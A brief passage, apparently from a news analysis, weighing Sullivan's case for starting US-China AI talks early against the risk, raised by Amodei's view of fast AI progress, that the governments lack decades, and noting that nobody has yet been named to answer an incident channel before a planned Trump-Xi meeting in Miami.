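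Sullivan replies to the sceptics that slow progress is a reason to start early, since the nuclear agreements took years to design and decades of diplomacy to maintain. This is a good argument for talking, but it gives less reason to expect the talks to succeed. If Amodei is right about how quickly AI is advancing, the two governments may not have decades. They have also not yet said publicly who would answer the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and could at least settle that question then.
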